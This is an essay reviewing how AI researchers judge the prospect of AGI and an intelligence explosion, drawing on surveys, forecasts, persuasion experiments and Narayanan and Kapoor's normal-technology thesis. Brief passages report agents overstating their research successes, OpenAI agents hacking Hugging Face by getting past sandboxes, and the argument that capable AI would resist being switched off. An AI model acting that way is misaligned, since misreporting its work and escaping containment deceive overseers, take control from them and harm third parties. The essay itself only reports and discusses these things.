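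In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors judged the results and rejected both. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published the conclusion under the title *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

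Both tests suggest that AI is weaker at having and judging ideas than at carrying them out. But the tests are very small, and they set a high standard, since most human researchers would not invent a leading training method in a week either. The overstated write-ups may be a more serious problem for an automated loop. If each generation of AI builds on the last one's results, false claims of success will waste experiments until someone finds the errors.

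The companies' own figures show rapid change on shorter tasks. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

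These numbers cover the work that staff chose to hand over, so they don't measure how much faster research as a whole became. If having ideas and judging results takes up a third of a researcher's time, automating everything else would at most triple the pace. Chan and colleagues agree that the gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion. They expect the gap to narrow, partly because the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that trend continues, AI would be able to complete projects several months long by mid-2028.

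### Who thinks it possible

The Chan paper has 22 authors, including three winners of the Turing Award. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio won for their work on neural networks, and Andrew Barto for his work on reinforcement learning. Another author, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, co-wrote the 2012 AAAI panel report that Thorstad begins his article with. That report criticized a tendency "to dwell on radical long-term outcomes of AI research", but the Chan paper recommends that governments prepare for such an outcome.

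A researcher can therefore take an intelligence explosion seriously without losing standing in the field. The list doesn't show how many researchers do, because people who reject the idea would not have signed. Some of the signatories are philosophers, economists or lawyers rather than machine learning researchers, and a few work for companies that are trying to automate AI research. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The signatories wrote that the evidence is preliminary and sometimes mixed, and that the possibility of an explosion is serious enough to prepare for, but they did not forecast that one will happen.

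Some prominent doubters still think an intelligence explosion is possible. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast on 27 November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation, much later than many people at AI companies expect. He still gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

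## The argument that AI will change the world slowly, like other technologies

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue that even if AI systems become better than people at most office work, with or without an intelligence explosion, the economy would still take decades to change. They made this case in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 15,000-word essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025 and that they are expanding into a book. They count even electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan puts AI on the scale of the industrial revolution.

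Their argument about speed has four steps:

1. AI affects society when people use it, not when a company develops it.
2. A new method has to become a product, people have to adopt the product, and organisations and laws have to adjust to it.
3. Each stage has its own speed limit, and the later ones depend on people and institutions, which change slowly.
4. Better methods therefore cannot transform the economy quickly, however fast they improve.

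### From a new model to a changed profession

If a new model can read contracts, a software company may still need a year to turn it into a product that reliably cites the right clause. Lawyers then need months to learn when to check its work. A firm that bills by the hour also loses money when it saves time, and a licensed lawyer still has to take responsibility for the advice. A better model would shorten product development, but it wouldn't remove the delays caused by hourly billing and professional responsibility.

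Slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example, a measure and some obstacles for each stage.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers all pursuing the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps users | Unreliability, and the last details of making it work |
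| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Time to learn, safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Reorganisation, laws and norms |

According to the slides, about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and this use raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of the range imply that AI made those hours about 25% more productive. These figures predate the agents of 2026, and hours of use are a poor measure of an agent that works while its user does something else.

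A forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, provides some evidence that AI can gain the abilities people expect without affecting society in the ways they expect. In 2021 he predicted what AI would be like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which he conceded.

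Narayanan also thinks slow adoption holds back the methods themselves. He argues that models have learned most of what the internet can teach them and now have to learn by doing, as self-driving cars did over decades. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a sympathetic analysis, asks whether this means nobody can develop AGI in an "ivory tower". The proofs of 2026 count against that idea in mathematics, where a model can practise without customers, but the idea is more plausible for nursing or management.

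### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think people overrate intelligence when they ask whether a sufficiently intelligent machine could find a way around these limits. They argue that what matters for society is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, and that people gained theirs more through technology than through better brains. They see AI as another technology that people can use, so they think the relevant comparison is between AI alone and people working with AI.

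*AI is not normal technology*, a reply published in 2026, objects that this makes the claim true by definition, because every improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the person using it. For example, after Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he promoted teams of a human and a computer, which he said could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By about 2013, the human added nothing to the team. A person with a chess program is still at least as good as the program, but only by playing the moves it recommends.

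Narayanan answers that most tasks aren't like chess. People lose at chess because they cannot calculate enough, whereas the obstacle in medical research is missing knowledge, and even a cleverer researcher has to wait for the trial. In other tasks, people may already be close to the best possible performance. The essay predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly teams with simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people "to act against their own self-interest".

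The forecasting prediction has held so far, though perhaps not for long. *AI is not normal technology* cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models had overtaken the median member of the public and were about 20% behind superforecasters, with parity projected for mid-2027. To refute the prediction, AI would have to go beyond parity and clearly outperform good teams that have their own software.

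### Testing the prediction about persuasion

The evidence on persuasion is much better. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics and had paid time to prepare, and the best performers could win up to £1,000.

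The table shows how far each group of people shifted opinion on average, compared with a chat about a neutral subject, and how many points further AI shifted it.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

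The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by about 7 pence, while the AI increased it by about 21.

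These results contradict the broad idea that trained people are already near the limit of persuasion, since AI moved opinion about one and a half times as far as some of the best debaters in the world. They do not strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interest. Agreeing with a policy isn't acting against one's own interest, and giving a few pence to a children's charity hardly is. The debaters also worked alone and could not paste in prepared text, whereas the prediction was mainly about teams with tools.

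The reason for AI's lead is more favourable to Narayanan. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, so it was apparently no better at choosing what to say in fifty words. It won by making about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 when slowed down, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Persuasion by text is therefore more like chess than Narayanan and Kapoor expected, because people lose at it by being slower, and nobody has to slow the AI down outside an experiment.

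Most of the effect also faded among participants surveyed again five to ten months later, with AI's effect falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to a statistically undetectable 0.4. Neither AI nor human persuasion had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues add that a persuasive AI still has to reach its audience, and that how many people see a message can matter more than how persuasive it is. This supports the distinction between intelligence and power, even though AI did better at the task than the essay suggests it would.

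### The keynote in Seoul

Narayanan presented the argument to machine learning researchers in July 2026, as an invited speaker at the International Conference on Machine Learning. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) addressed their anxiety about their own jobs. If AI will soon replace everything people do, he said, the sensible response may be to get rich quickly, before their skills lose their value. If AI will amplify what people do, this is the best time to build skills, and anyone who wrongly bets on replacement wastes that time.

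Narayanan defended the normal technology framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. This is a concession, because he and Kapoor had said in their 2025 guide that their account held even if AI could improve itself. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, also quoted him as saying that self-improvement would be no exception to the usual patterns. In Seoul he told researchers to take self-improvement seriously, though he was "not particularly losing sleep over it". He argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

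The two positions are compatible if a sudden jump in ability would still have to pass through products, customers and laws. But someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2028 can doubt that condition and still agree that the framework is correct until then.

Narayanan ended with a vision of "co-superintelligence", in which people and AI together achieve what neither could alone. Some researchers at AI companies had already argued for something similar. In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, written at Meta, Weston and Foerster (2025) call self-improving AI "fraught with danger" and say it may be slow to achieve. They would rather build systems that do research alongside people.

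Narayanan wrote that he was "thrilled by the talk's reception". The conference had more than 20,000 people on site, and its programme listed an overflow room "with Improved Audio", which may have been provided because the audience was large or because the sound was poor. AIhub's (2026) collection of posts from the conference includes the organisers' notice of the talk but no attendee's opinion of it. The invitation shows that the organisers thought the argument worth hearing, but a warm reception may show only that people who were anxious about AI found the talk reassuring.

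A little more evidence comes from practitioners. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) says the essay "validates what many of us have been feeling", namely that the urgent problems are careful deployment and the gap between benchmarks and working products. These readers evidently held this view already, so the essay stated their opinion well but did not change it.

### How quickly can people adopt AI?

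The main replies accept that institutions are slow but deny that this will matter for long. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by the AI Futures Project forecasters behind *AI 2027*, rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are speed limits on its progress. The forecasters expect AI to start improving itself within two to ten years.

Much of the delay in adopting a technology comes from work such as connecting it to a company's records, rewriting procedures and training staff. An AI agent might do most of this work itself, whereas electric motors could not redesign a factory. theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, says he has heard no reason why AI could not do anything a person can, including managing other AIs. If he is right, the learning curves in Narayanan's table largely disappear, but the laws remain. An agent that could run a hospital's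 operating schedule still needs the hospital's permission, and somebody has to be liable when it makes a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor say this is why many limits on AI are, and should be, outside the system.

Digital work should also have fewer obstacles than physical work, since a company can deliver a new model to every customer overnight without rebuilding anything. *AI is not normal technology* therefore compares AI with smartphones and social media, which took off in years rather than decades. Radiology fits this argument poorly. The scans are digital files, and in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. But in May 2026 the journalist Derek Thompson reported that radiologists' employment and wages were still rising. He also quoted François Chollet as saying that AI could not yet do any job that existed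 in 2022 from start to finish, not even a translator's.

Software development is changing much faster. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's staff wrote code by hand until 2023, then copied short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that edit whole files.

Slow change across the economy as a whole can hide a fast change in AI research. Suppose that AI research makes up 0.1% of all work. If AI took over all of it and nothing else, the share of work that AI does would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, and an economist would barely notice. Yet no other part of the economy would have to change for AI to start improving itself. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, from the historian's newsletter How to Think About Technology (2026), could therefore be right that people are adopting generative AI in "the most normal way imaginable", even if the AI companies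 are changing abnormally fast.

National statistics are the right evidence on whether most people's work will soon be unrecognisable, and so far they support Narayanan and Kapoor. They are much weaker evidence on whether AI's abilities are about to jump, the exception he allowed in Seoul.

### Slow change after AGI

None of the four steps requires AGI to be impossible, or even far away. Narayanan and Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", but they expect AI to become far more capable. One reader, in *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, understood Narayanan to mean that something very like AGI would arrive gradually over the next few decades. The 2025 guide warns people who were drawn to the thesis by the disappointing launch of GPT-5 that they may have misunderstood it, because the thesis does not depend on AI being weak. For the same reason, the proofs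 of 2026 do not refute it.

This probably helps explain its appeal to researchers who find impossibility arguments unconvincing. Hanna, the roboticist who expects machines to match people in her lifetime, could accept all of it. So could many of the researchers who, according to the UCL team, see AI more as a normal technology than as a potential superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim is that AI affects society through a long chain of human decisions. They call this "a very weak claim" and say that some readers find it almost tautological. A researcher can agree with this claim without agreeing that the chain takes decades.

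That timescale depends on which sort of AGI arrives. A system that matched people at intellectual tasks, but was expensive and not yet trusted by customers, could spread as slowly as electricity did. The machines described in the AI Impacts surveys would do every task better and more cheaply than people, including the work of putting the machines into use, so it is much harder to see what would hold them back for decades. Only laws, or customers who insisted on dealing with a person, would still slow them down.

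## What changes researchers' minds

Three studies have come close to measuring whether arguments change machine learning researchers' minds, but all three tested arguments for taking the dangers of AI seriously rather than arguments against AGI.

### Gates's interviews

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, months before the release of ChatGPT. Nearly all of them were chosen from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine learning conferences. Gates asked when they expected advanced AI, meaning roughly AGI, and presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off.

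The researchers were split on both arguments. Many who disagreed thought that developers would solve these problems in their normal work, or that testing and supervision would catch them. Some pointed out that people don't reliably do what others intend either. These objections are about danger, and most take very capable machines for granted.

Three quarters of the researchers said at some point that humanity would eventually build AGI, while 22% thought it never would. Most often, this second group said they couldn't see AGI coming from current progress. That is a reason to doubt present methods, but it doesn't support the claim that AGI will never be built. Turing complained in 1950 about people who judged all possible machines by the ones they had seen.

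Some of these opinions were not very firm. Thirty people said at some point that AGI would not happen, but nine of them also estimated when it might. Four said more than 200 years, three said 50 to 200, and two said less than 50. Gates's team checked four of these transcripts and found that the estimate came after the denial, which suggests that these people had reconsidered. A survey might therefore have counted 30 people who ruled AGI out at the start of the conversations but only 21 at the end. Gates's impression was that people who had not thought about the question before were the most likely to revise their answers.

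Five or six months later, 51% of participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for one conversation, but "a lasting effect" could mean anything from reversing an opinion to learning a new term, and only 41% had heard of AI alignment before. Gates also had no comparison group. Between the interview and the follow-up, OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 and Google announced PaLM, then its largest language model, and either could also have changed participants' beliefs.

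### Which texts researchers like

Later in 2022, Gates and Collin Burns asked randomly chosen conference authors to rate several introductions to AI risk. Twenty-eight people scored each text from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative they found it. The highest ratings went to a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley. A recorded talk by Gates and an essay by Samuel Bowman, a language researcher at New York University, came next. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's text was rated lowest, just below Ajeya Cotra's, although people already worried about AI tend to admire both. In their comments, respondents asked for experimental evidence and for authors who worked on AI, and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

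Researchers can like a text without being persuaded by it. Readers of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's posts say little about the risk itself, so they may have scored well because they contained less to disagree with. The respondents probably also knew that Gates, whose talk they were rating, had not yet paid them. One reader suggested repeating the study with the authors' names swapped, to test how much the respondents simply preferred well-known machine learning researchers. Gates and Burns did not have the money or the access to researchers to do this.

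If the same tastes apply to arguments against AGI, researchers would rather read Dettmers on computer memory than Lucas on Gödel's theorem, regardless of which argument is better. This could partly explain why researchers have responded so little to philosophical arguments that AGI is impossible.

### Field's four readings

Field came closest to running an experiment on persuasion. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, read a randomly assigned passage, and rated the statements again. One passage was by Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, on machines that pursue the wrong goals. Another was from an essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, who warned about several technologies. A third was from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of AGI arriving within a few years. The fourth, included for comparison, was a WIRED article on the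 misuse of AI that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction.

Concern about catastrophic risks rose slightly after the readings, but the rise could have been due to chance, and no passage clearly worked better than the others. Field suggests that people may be defensive about their views. The experiment was also too small to detect much, since only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Given how much their answers varied, a passage would have needed to move the average by roughly half a point to a point on the five-point scale to stand out reliably, and few essays change experts' opinions that much in five minutes.

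Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is a much higher standard than matching people. Under that definition, 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI, and 42% called AGI too far away to worry about. AI safety researchers were far more confident in existing methods, with an average agreement of 3.57 out of 5 against 2.40 for academics. But every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, so there were probably only seven of them.

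Field also found that people who knew less about AI safety worried less about it, and suggests that unfamiliarity causes some of the scepticism. The scepticism could equally come first, since people who dismiss a danger have little reason to read about it. The relationship is also weak. Familiarity with "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying switched on, accounts for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated.

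Arguments against AGI may do more to help sceptics resist the case for AGI than to change the minds of people who accept it. In the written comments, two respondents rejected a passage they had just read with a general objection to extrapolating trends, which they seem to have held already. One said that by the same logic "eventually we would create sub-planck length transistors", smaller than any length that physics can make sense of. The other compared the passage to Ray Kurzweil's use of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to argue that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons would have human-level intelligence.

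### The experiment nobody has run

There seems to be no published experiment that measured machine learning researchers' opinions before and after they read an argument against AGI. Such an experiment would not be hard to run. A few hundred conference authors could estimate the chance that present methods will reach AGI, then each read either LeCun on compounding errors, van Rooij and colleagues' proof, Dettmers on hardware, or something unrelated. Half of each group could also read the best reply. Asking everyone again six months later would show whether any effect lasted, including among those who had read the reply.

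A longer exchange of arguments may not change many more minds. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament in which 169 forecasters, about half of them superforecasters, estimated the risks of several catastrophes. They had incentives to write rationales that would improve other people's forecasts, but the two sides on AI barely converged. One participant, who noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, complained that many superforecasters thought the recent progress was hype and that it was almost impossible to get them to look at it closely. The forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

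### Seeing it work

ChatGPT and its successors changed the minds of some researchers who had known the arguments for years. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI. He said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. Yoshua Bengio had publicly discussed the dangers of AI with Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun in 2019. In 2023 he said he thought human-level AI could be five to twenty years away, though he had previously expected it to take decades or centuries.

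Arguments still played a part. One of Hinton's reasons for changing his mind was that many copies of a model running on digital computers can each learn something different and then share all of it, which brains can't do. This had been true for as long as people had trained neural networks, but it became much more worrying once the models could do something impressive.

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and saw the same systems, but Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, describes him as the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about the risks. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. LeCun said that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments that are supposed to contain them. He may be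 right about who was at fault, but his explanation doesn't address how capable agents must be to break into another company's computers.

Scott Aaronson changed his mind about AI. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he recalls that twenty years ago he and his colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems. Both have now happened, and he is impatient with sceptics who deny having doubted that they would and name some new feat that would convince them.

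Changing the test is sometimes reasonable. Many people once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess at the highest level, but Deep Blue beat the world champion and could do nothing but play chess. Sceptics who dropped chess as a test could say exactly what the machine lacked. It is harder to say what is missing from a system that proves theorems, writes software and wins unfamiliar games, though a sceptic can still point to work that takes months to learn.

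The clearest changes of mind in 2026 come from people who work near machine learning rather than in it. The mathematician Daniel Litt started a thread in March 2025 mocking inflated predictions about AI. He later conceded his bet against AI writing a paper worthy of a prestigious mathematics journal, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*.

People have also moved in the other direction. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, and thought that by August AI might manage half of all software tasks that take a person eight hours. Instead, the length of task that AI could manage was doubling about every 135 days, somewhat faster than the historical rate of 210 days but without the jump he had considered possible. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines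 in 2025?*, says many people, himself included, became very excited when the first reasoning models arrived and then changed their minds back. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, he finds the following year's evidence less decisive than it looks, and says models still struggle with complicated work such as running a real shop.

Most of these people changed their minds because of a result, or because a result they expected didn't come. But these examples can't show how common such changes are, because the news covers famous researchers who reverse a lifelong opinion and not those who read the same results and keep theirs. LeCun gets attention for keeping his opinion only because his two co-winners changed theirs.

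### Todd's scorecard

Forecasts are better evidence than recollections because nobody can adjust them afterwards. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, reviewed 18 months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

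| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
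| Solving a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | Most forecasters: none yet | None yet |

The researchers' forecast for mathematics was wrong by 28 years. Todd also did badly, giving such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, was one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

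Todd blames some of his errors on dismissing small gains at low scores as trivial. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, and a few more doublings take a system most of the way to 100%. He had also been unsure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would continue, so he assumed a rate between the old one and the new one.

His selection of forecasts affects the verdict. Most of them concern tests with answers that a computer can check, where AI has improved fastest. The last row of the table is what Narayanan and Kapoor would have predicted. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the loudest public predictions and finds that only one of the five it has settled came true. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the mathematical olympiad, but it did not make radiologists obsolete or become smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This isn't a fair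 sample either, because it has only five predictions and they were chosen for being loud.

The accuracy of researchers' forecasts also depends on the period. They have not always underestimated the pace of progress, and one remarkable year in mathematics accounts for much of their recent error. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts for that year were mostly close. Forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath and the best model scored 40.7%, though they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, an earlier review of the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey, judged the experts "just right".

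Forecasters on all sides also tend to be too sure of themselves. Carlini, a machine learning researcher, asked readers for ranges they were 90% confident would contain the right answer. On one question, the ranges were so narrow and far apart that at most half of the readers could be right.

### Why the same result moves some people and not others

Almost everybody was surprised by the mathematics of 2026, but surprise alone doesn't settle whether present methods will reach AGI. What matters is how much more likely the result was if they will than if they won't:

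new odds = old odds × (chance of the result if the claim is true ÷ chance if it is false)

Suppose that Hanna, the roboticist, and her colleague Piet each gave present methods a 20% chance of reaching AGI, or odds of 1 to 4. Both were astonished when AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Hanna thinks mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check every step. Beforehand, she would have put the chance of such a proof by 2026 at 5% if present methods lead to AGI and 4% if they don't. The proof therefore raises her odds by a quarter, and her 20% becomes about 24%. Piet thought a proof like that would take real insight, so he would have put those chances at 5% and 0.5%. His odds rise tenfold, and his 20% becomes about 71%.

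Piet and Hanna have both done the arithmetic correctly, but they disagree about whether success in mathematics requires the abilities that AGI would need elsewhere, which is a matter for argument. If an essay with no new results convinced Piet that problems with checkable answers are a special case, he would be nearly as sceptical as Hanna. Arguments therefore matter even to researchers who say they believe only demonstrations, because they need arguments to decide what a demonstration is evidence of.

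This works only if people settle their numbers honestly. It is easy to decide after the event that one had always expected it.

### Wrong, or only late

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) lists this as a failure and notes that Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997. That was 29 years later than predicted, but anyone who had concluded in 1968 that computers would never play championship chess would also have been wrong. Simon and Newell were largely wrong about the method too, since they hoped to imitate human reasoning and Deep Blue won mainly by searching about 200 million positions a second.

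The archive has many more such dates, including Marvin Minsky's 1970 forecast of a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. These dates are good evidence that AI researchers' confident forecasts deserve little trust, but poor evidence that AGI is impossible, because people can repeatedly predict a possible thing too early.

A bad theory can also survive indefinitely if its defenders say that each failed prediction was only early. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, show one way to avoid this, which is to give revised dates that can also turn out to be wrong. They estimated that progress on the measures in their scenario was running at about 65% of the speed they had predicted, and later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the rise from fully automated programming to superintelligence would move from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029.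 They also expect slower growth in computing power to delay it further. If the new dates prove wrong and they simply lower their estimate of the speed again, it will be fair to start doubting the scenario itself rather than its dates.

Critics also need to make predictions that could prove them wrong. In December 2025, Dettmers predicted one or two more years of gains from scaling. If scaling still improves models in 2029, he could say that the limit exists but is further away. LeCun has less room to adjust his claim, because he said that errors would multiply in any long answer from a language model unless somebody redesigned the models. Long, correct answers therefore count against his argument, unless reinforcement learning and tools amount to the redesign he had in mind. Someone who says only that AGI will come eventually can't be proved wrong by its failure to appear, because they have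 set no deadline.

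## Why universities and frontier laboratories judge differently

University researchers tend to be more sceptical about AGI than researchers at frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models. The most detailed evidence on why comes from Field and colleagues, who interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. They asked whether AI would automate AI research and whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

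### The 25 interviews

Seven of the interviewees worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, the five companies that Field and colleagues count as frontier laboratories. Four had left one of these companies. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the remaining five worked at other companies or nonprofits.

Only two interviewees clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. These findings are compatible because AI can improve AI without causing explosive growth. The interviewees disagreed mainly about how AI research could come to be automated. Most researchers at frontier laboratories saw a clear path through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome.

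The sample probably understates outright rejection. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and did not choose them at random. They found seven of the 25 interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and ten through recommendations and contacts, some from an AI safety training programme. People who think the idea is nonsense seldom write papers about it. Field identified the recurring themes alone, and Anthropic's model Claude sorted the interviewees into categories such as "clear path" and "major obstacles". Nobody checked how often a second person would have agreed with Field's coding.

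Interviewees mentioned computing power as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen interviewees distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. One PhD student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models learn what is typical. Two thought producing ideas would be easy and telling good ones from bad would be the bottleneck. Both optimists and sceptics distinguished between ideas and execution, so their disagreement does not come from one side overlooking the difference.

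Field and colleagues also asked what evidence would change people's minds or show that progress was speeding up. Some of the answers were specific enough to check.

| Interviewee | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Frontier researcher | AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours |
| Professor in China | A model writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct |
| PhD student | AI proposes a new way to refine trained models and shows that it works at large scale |
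| Nonprofit researcher | AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided |
| Researcher at a large technology company | Models get better at judging research ideas in fields they were not trained on |

Others wanted demonstrations such as success in mathematics competitions or the discovery of new algorithms. The proofs of 2026 went well beyond competition mathematics. The PhD student's test looks harder to pass, since the models that Epoch AI asked to invent a training method in October 2026 achieved only a small part of the gain from the method humans had invented. Interviewing the same 25 people again would show whether they changed their minds when the evidence they had asked for arrived.

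### What people inside the companies can see

One explanation for the divide is that frontier researchers see progress earlier and more closely. A former frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that people in the laboratories remember what models could do two and four years ago and the objections that "just turned out to be false".

Anthropic's survey of its own staff provides some support for this. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of staff expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. More than half of the staff think AI could do at least four-fifths of their current work by then, compared with 5% of American workers. According to a Korean summary, PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the company polled 1,334 employees from 9 to 12 August 2026 and 10,980 members of the public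 later that month.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. If knowledge of secret models explained the gap, staff would probably have rated present AI much more highly than the public did, unless they were thinking only of released models. Experience of using AI seems a better explanation. Among Americans who use AI at work, 26% said that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August AI agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The study also tracked individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. People who have seen this happen have a reason to expect more of it, although it may not continue.

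The survey is weaker evidence about machine learning researchers than it looks. Anthropic polled every department, so the 91% includes people who work in sales and law. It compared its staff with the public rather than with academics who study AI, who know far more about it than the average adult. Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and the analysis left those answers out. Staff could skip a question but could not answer "don't know".

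When the polling company repeated its survey of the public in late September, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. AI had solved a major open problem in mathematics earlier that month. If that news caused the rise, public evidence can change outsiders' expectations, but the rise closed only a tenth of the gap.

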